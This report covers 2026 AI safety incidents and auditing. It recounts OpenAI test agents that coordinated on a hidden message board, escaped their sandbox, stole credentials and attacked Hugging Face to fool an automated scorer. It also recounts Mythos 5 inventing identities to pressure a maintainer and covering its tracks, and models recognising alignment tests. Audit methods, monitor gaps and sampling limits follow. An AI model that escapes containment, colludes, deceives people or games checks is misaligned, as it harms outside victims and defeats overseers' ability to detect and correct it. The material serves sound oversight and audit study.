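OpenAI quickly knew what had happened in the September escape, but it still paused training of its most capable models. It then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should show that its monitoring and containment are adequate before it continues training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

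This reasoning comes from the summer's incidents, in which models did harm long before release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already called for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. A model in training may not yet behave well, so the lab has to rely on a sandbox to contain it and a monitor to raise the alarm if the sandbox fails. Good intentions elsewhere in the company do little to make up for weakness in either.

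OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company was using safety cases by November. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from.

Response records provide much of the evidence for a safety case. For example, the replay of the Hugging Face attack suggests that staff would now have more than a day to intervene. But OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like when it built the new system, and a different attack could be quieter or faster. The September escape happened only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions, so a safety case that relied on the network being sealed would have been wrong. One that also relied on the monitor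 would have held up better.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but he thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented "the real versions" of it. Companies may fall short of that because the safeguards are expensive. Help Net Security puts the extra computing for monitoring at about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored, and O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that cautious companies could lose ground to less cautious ones. A lab under that pressure might write a weaker safety case without anyone outside noticing.

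OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Casar's objection to Anthropic also applies here. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the July incidents, and he replied in his letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

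## What could investigators establish about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Outside investigators could establish a good deal about how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less about why the agents were inclined to do it. The investigators saw more evidence than outsiders usually get, including the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, and they couldn't run the model that did most of the damage.

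### How the attack unfolded

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory. On 8 July some agents began using Artifactory as a message board.

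Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet through Artifactory, and on 10 July found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day they broke into the company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

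| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and start the message board |
| 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
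| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |

OpenAI recognised the attack as its own nine days after the first break-in and notified Hugging Face the same day. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

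### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

A tool that monitors for unusual account activity raised the 19 July alert because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken even longer to find out about that attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances, first when the agents sent messages and accessed the internet without authorisation in late May, and again with the alert of 27 June. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders investigating the next day found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt version and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt version came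 online.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Their staff had repaired the weakness in Artifactory, but the next set of agents looked for another.

OpenAI also concedes that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' coding agents rather than research work like this test. The gap mattered because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. OpenAI later ran the review system it offers to Codex users on a set of these runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the outside investigators couldn't check them because their remit didn't cover safeguards.

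### Six days and seven questions

METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who joined them under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits ending on 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free API credits, and used roughly $400,000 of these to have AI models analyse the evidence.

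The agreement limited them to seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked them to add.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To break into a program through one specified weakness only |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Message board on 8 July, credentials on 10 July, break-in on 11 July |
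| How did they reason? | Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, with assignments, vetoes and shared tools |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The list of what they could not examine is longer:

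- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they attacked
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned remedies would work
- the agents' earlier misconduct in training
- the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July
- whether agents had used the same message board to attack other targets
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
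- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, but nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read date from 7 July or later. It ended before 19 July, when agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI storage system. OpenAI's report therefore covers the harm to Hugging Face far better than the danger to OpenAI.

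### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on staff to supply the data they requested. If OpenAI had left out the worst transcripts, by accident or otherwise, the investigators might not have been able to tell from the rest.

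The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. A complete set should include one for every message.

The investigators first tried this test on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and concluded that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

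For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. An outsider can judge whether such a rule makes sense, and it leaves the lab little room to choose which transcripts to supply.

Wijk and colleagues then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, and found no author for the last one. Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, presumably because of a counting error. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a fair estimate, but a sample of 100 can't establish it very precisely, since a true share just under 95% could also produce 99 matches.

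Some of the agents' transcripts stopped early, and others lost stretches when an agent's container reset to an earlier state. One agent sent a message about three and a half hours after its transcript ended. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators thought they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity.

This test could find missing transcripts but not missing messages. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and outside services, though searches of the transcripts suggested this was a small minority of the traffic. More seriously, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. A hash chain would have helped to detect deletions if someone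 had kept copies of the hashes elsewhere.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsified entries, all obvious tests, though better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI handed over.

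### Reconstructing when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing available. The investigators needed them to work out who had influenced whom, so they produced their own timestamps.

Now and then an agent learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly:

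t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps from one to the other, and k is the position of the step being estimated. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:20, the estimated time for the fourth of those steps is 14:08. The real time could be quite different if one of the ten steps was a 15-minute download.

They tested this method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and a time with close neighbours is easy to estimate.

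The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen the clock, and the reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between fixed points, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten estimates could fairly easily all be accurate even if one in five estimates overall were badly wrong.

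The timestamps are accurate enough for following events over several days, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents discovered something first. When a few agents appeared to have made a discovery before the one that announced it, the investigators acknowledged that the timestamps might be wrong.

### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person working full-time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts for twelve things, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote up what they found. People spot-checked the write-ups, which came to well over a thousand pages, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis for some of the searches.

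The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified entries.

The AI analysts could also be too sympathetic to the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

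GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to examine the evidence, had also taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check on its analysis.

These problems affect some findings more than others. If an AI analyst reports that an agent used a stolen password, a person can check the transcript, but confirming a report that hardly any agents tried to deceive people would require searching all the records again. The investigators' conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore weaker than their conclusion that agents often tried to get around automated checks.

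### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI and the investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the message board, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving their sandbox.

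The investigators' version is more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also fits the messages from the day or so before the attack, most of which were about fooling the scorer. If it is right, keeping solutions off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the break-in.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The total of about 700 includes agents that only helped prepare, such as by looking for exposed credentials. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, then reasoned that the task was impossible and that their peers were taking part. A few held back. One vetoed a plan to email a real person because it regarded this as social engineering, although it had found the credentials that started the attack.

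A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The investigators couldn't test any of these explanations on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Anthropic had been able to rerun parts of Mythos 5's attack, but Wijk and colleagues could only read what OpenAI's model had written. They couldn't find out what it would have done if, say, it had had an easy way to report the problem. Deactivating and encrypting a model that has just broken into another company's systems is a sensible first step, but it shouldn't rule out later experiments in a sealed environment.

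### Did OpenAI dictate the terms?

OpenAI defined the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in their private version. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In response to OpenAI's comments, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

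The investigators had some protection because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Critics thought this was far too little. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader said the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why nobody outside was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut off the free credits or invite nobody next time if it was displeased. This critic wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane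 crashes.

METR concedes part of this in its report. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, and think the exercise sets a strong precedent.

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, so the report doesn't address these criticisms, but the company had given reasons for several of the terms. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. It attributed many of the redactions to intellectual property. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had also said that the assessment would inform its own report, which suggests that it saw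 the investigators partly as contributors to its inquiry.

The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, but the dispute over the transcripts shows that the investigators had some influence. On 3 August they asked for broader data and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the data would take substantial time. In their next draft, the investigators wrote that the set of transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked this, agreed, and invited them back to work with a much fuller set. The investigators' freedom to publish the weakness of their evidence probably helped them get better evidence. Still, the decision was OpenAI's, and a less cooperative lab could have published with the gap or cancelled the project.

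### The access METR asks for

In a post on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR described what it considers a proper investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which labs would keep systematic records of cases where agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. By the time of the post, METR had documented 44 such cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

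| What METR asks for | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Origins in training out of scope |

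The lack of training data matters most for finding the cause. OpenAI looked for the cause itself and found that in one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it instead got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings for weaknesses more often as one of the main model's training runs went on. This is a plausible origin for the July behaviour, but only OpenAI has been able to examine the evidence.

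METR wants outside researchers to be able to run classifiers over training data to count how often something like this happened. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. If a model trained without the tasks that rewarded cheating no longer tried to break out, that would be much better evidence of the cause than any transcript. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts for the public sooner.

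## What can an outside auditor verify, and with what access?

An outside auditor can verify a good deal about what a lab has done and what its models can do, but can rarely show that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden goal or an unrecorded run. METR asks for very deep access because it wants to learn why models misbehave. An auditor checking a single claim often needs less access, depending on the claim.

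### Matching the method to the claim

Suppose the lab in the salary folder example makes six claims about its agent and how it supervises it.

| Claim | Audit method | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't carry out a serious cyberattack | Testing | Queries, ideally with safeguards switched off |
| The monitor catches 90% of misconduct | Seeded test cases | The monitor and the queue of transcripts it reads |
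| The lab's own test results are correct | Re-running a sample of the tests | Test code, raw results and the model |
| The lab followed its release policy | Sampling decision records, interviews | Documents and staff |
| Customers get the model that testers examined | Inspecting configurations, comparing answers | Deployment settings and both versions of the model |
| The logs cover every run | Matching logs with computing records | Logs, billing data and hardware records |

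A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasises the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. In one cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that testers describe such a result as a lower bound.

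Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours without those successes. So an auditor checking what a model can do needs the transcripts of the test runs as well as the scores.

To test a monitor, an auditor can mix transcripts of known misconduct with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether monitors can catch agents doing side tasks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that human reviewers judge what the monitor flags, so the auditor should also check how they judge the planted cases, without telling them which cases those are. The test covers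 only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to stage.

Outside auditors sometimes can't practically re-run a lab's tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company instead had outside assessors spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results, and changed some of its procedures on their advice. Reviewers can find a badly designed experiment this way, but they still rely on the lab to report honestly what happened.

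An auditor needs almost no access to the model to check whether a lab followed its policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A lab with a weak policy could therefore pass a compliance review. For a compliance review, the auditor might pick several releases at random, ask for the checklist and the record of each decision, and interview the people who signed to learn whether they felt free to refuse, which a signature doesn't show.

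To confirm that customers get the model that testers examined, an auditor has to do more than compare version names. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures of models. For instance, an auditor could send the same thousand prompts to both versions and compare the patterns in the answers. But the same model can behave quite differently with a new tool, a weaker filter or another system prompt, so the auditor also has to inspect the settings to check that they haven't changed since the test.

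To address missing logs, Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, a way to look for undisclosed training or use of models by tracking how a lab uses its computing power. They consider this technically difficult and expect auditors to take most claims about computing on trust at the lower assurance levels.

### Queries, internals and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, auditors send the system inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity and train it further. With grey-box access, they can do only some of this. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the lab's own test results. Talking to staff can provide similar information.

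Their main argument against relying on queries alone is that nobody can try every input. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but can't prove from a finite number of queries that there are none without further assumptions. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. And if a filter blocks a dangerous answer, an auditor outside the system can't tell whether the model would have refused anyway, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

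Access to internals allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed this way on open-weight models. An auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples, which sometimes brings back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

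Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples in which the answers didn't differ. An auditor who also has access to internals can test whether the model's internal activity reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

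Documents help the auditor decide where to look. If they show that the lab's internal tests covered biology thoroughly but hacking only lightly, an auditor with two weeks should probably spend them on hacking. Training data can also help the auditor trace a fault to its source.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more favorable to query-only access and treats it as the minimum an audit needs, because queries produce evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks for the company than deeper access. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also ask when an auditor needs more. Their argument is still a good reason to be wary of an audit that consists only of reading the lab's documents.

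### Measuring what extra access buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how those three resources affect an auditor's performance. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. To vary access, they changed how far into the audited model the probe could see, from the final answer back through the layers of internal calculation that led to it. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and compute by changing the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings and compared how well the probes did.

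In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 such classifiers. Except with the smaller probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to measure it.

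In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it used. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers made the cheating much easier to detect, probably because internal calculations are harder to fake convincingly than an answer.

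The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, which were hidden from the probe. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

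| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though for Mistral, one of the four models, the probe kept improving with more layers. Larger probes helped only a little.

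Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, because an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another. For example, a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer many more queries instead, which might be a worthwhile exchange for a fairness audit.

The probe does worse on kinds of lies that weren't in its training data. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on such lies, and for one type it was close to chance on two of the models. More access or data sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the probe had fit peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor looking for deception at a lab usually won't have labelled examples of lies by the model being audited, so the auditor's score would probably be closer to 0.67 than to 0.98.

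The study also does not test most of Casper and colleagues' case. Its auditors never retrained a model, searched for attacks, read a document or interviewed anyone. In the study, "compute" means the size of a probe with at most about 200,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with the AI analysis that METR and Redwood needed for the Hugging Face transcripts.

### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading whole audits rather than single tests, with higher levels for audits that have more time, access and independence. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

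| Level | Access | What it adds | Length and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, some internal documents | Finds dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Finds carelessness and selective reporting of results | Months; $1 million or more |
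| 3, high | All models' internals, training data, any record or employee, continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Years; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Finds deliberate deception, even by a determined and well-funded lab | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

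A level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the lab's own tests and confirmed that the lab followed its release procedure. Both auditors still assume that the lab isn't lying. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the lab's statements at face value, and at level 2 it assumes that the records it didn't sample resemble those it did.

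The higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company. An auditor who tests only the customer version of the invoice agent may miss an internal version with far wider permissions. Components can also be dangerous in combination even if each is safe on its own. A lab may guard its API well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed, so a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

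In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described level 1 as the peak of current practice and projected that level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026. According to the paper, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The levels help in judging what an audit could have found, though real work can fall between them. No single level describes the access the Hugging Face investigators had. They read transcripts from OpenAI's own tests, a kind of record the paper lists at level 2, but they couldn't query the main model, which even a level 1 auditor could do.

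### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Sampling is often the only practical way to check records, and its limits are easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 runs at random from 10 million and finds no violations. If the true share of runs with violations is p, the chance of a clean sample of n runs is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

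The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If an auditor finds no violations in a sample of n = 3,000, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, because a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time if the rate were any higher. Across 10 million runs, that still allows for up to 10,000 violations.

| Runs sampled, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Violations possible in 10 million runs |
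|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The auditor would have to read about 2.6 million runs to rule out even ten violations. If the sample of 3,000 contained one violation, the upper limit would rise to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete. If 2% of runs were never logged, the auditor cannot sample those 200,000 runs, which may be the worst ones. It also assumes that the auditor chooses runs at random. A lab that knows in advance which runs the auditor will read can alter their records, so it should hand over a fixed list of runs, or a hash of that list, before the auditor draws the sample.

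The remaining assumption is that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who recognises 60% of them has in effect read 1,800 runs, and the limit rises to about 0.17%, or nearly 17,000 violations. The same adjustment applies to AI reviewers, such as the ones that overlooked falsified entries in the Hugging Face transcripts.

Random sampling is good for estimating how common a problem is but bad for finding a few serious cases. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

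An auditor can do better by sampling more heavily where the danger is greatest. If only 100,000 of the 10 million runs had access to sensitive credentials, 3,000 clean runs sampled from that group would put an upper bound of about 100 on its violations. That sample would provide no evidence about the other 9.9 million runs, so a sensible auditor would also draw a smaller random sample from those.

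The same arithmetic works for seeded test cases. A monitor that flags all 60 of them probably misses less than about 5% of similar cases. The rule is too rough for very small samples, but an exact calculation is possible. Anthropic's second monitor flagged all five transcripts of staged misconduct, which is compatible with missing up to 45% of such cases.

### What an audit can't settle

Some behaviour is too rare for any realistic test to detect. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something less than once in a million runs, testers would need three million runs in which it never happens. Even then, ten million runs in ordinary use could produce several cases.

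An audit also describes only the systems the auditor examined, and labs change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a release or serious incident, and would monitor fast-changing ones automatically. These measures keep an audit current but don't reveal how the next model will behave. For example, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning turned out to be much harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which no audit of the predecessor could have established.

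Models that recognise tests are a more basic problem. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew this was a test of its alignment, so it may have behaved well because it suspected that somebody was checking.

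Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a goal whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had the goal. Longer or cleverer tests may expose a hidden goal, but they can't prove that there isn't one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about bias. They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence doesn't support the claim, so a claim with fragile assurance can still be true.

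Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internals as well. They cite an experiment in which probes of internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Goyal and colleagues mention an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. These results are good reasons to give auditors more access, but they don't prove that auditors would find every hidden goal, because Goyal and colleagues' probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. Seth and Sankarapu don't think the methods are mature enough to fill the gap. For now, an auditor can honestly report that it found no hidden goal and describe how thoroughly it searched.

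### When the test itself does harm

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can let it use them on outsiders. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that two independent testers, one of them AISI, had found models trying to break into other people's systems, sometimes successfully.

In late July AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, asking agents to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. About a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved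 such actions, but the runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and material left by earlier ones.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

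OpenAI (2026) adds that its model, Sol, used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. Sol also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, though there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and concedes that it didn't reconsider quickly enough.

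Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, much as impossible tasks had encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat. But AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain what happened, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

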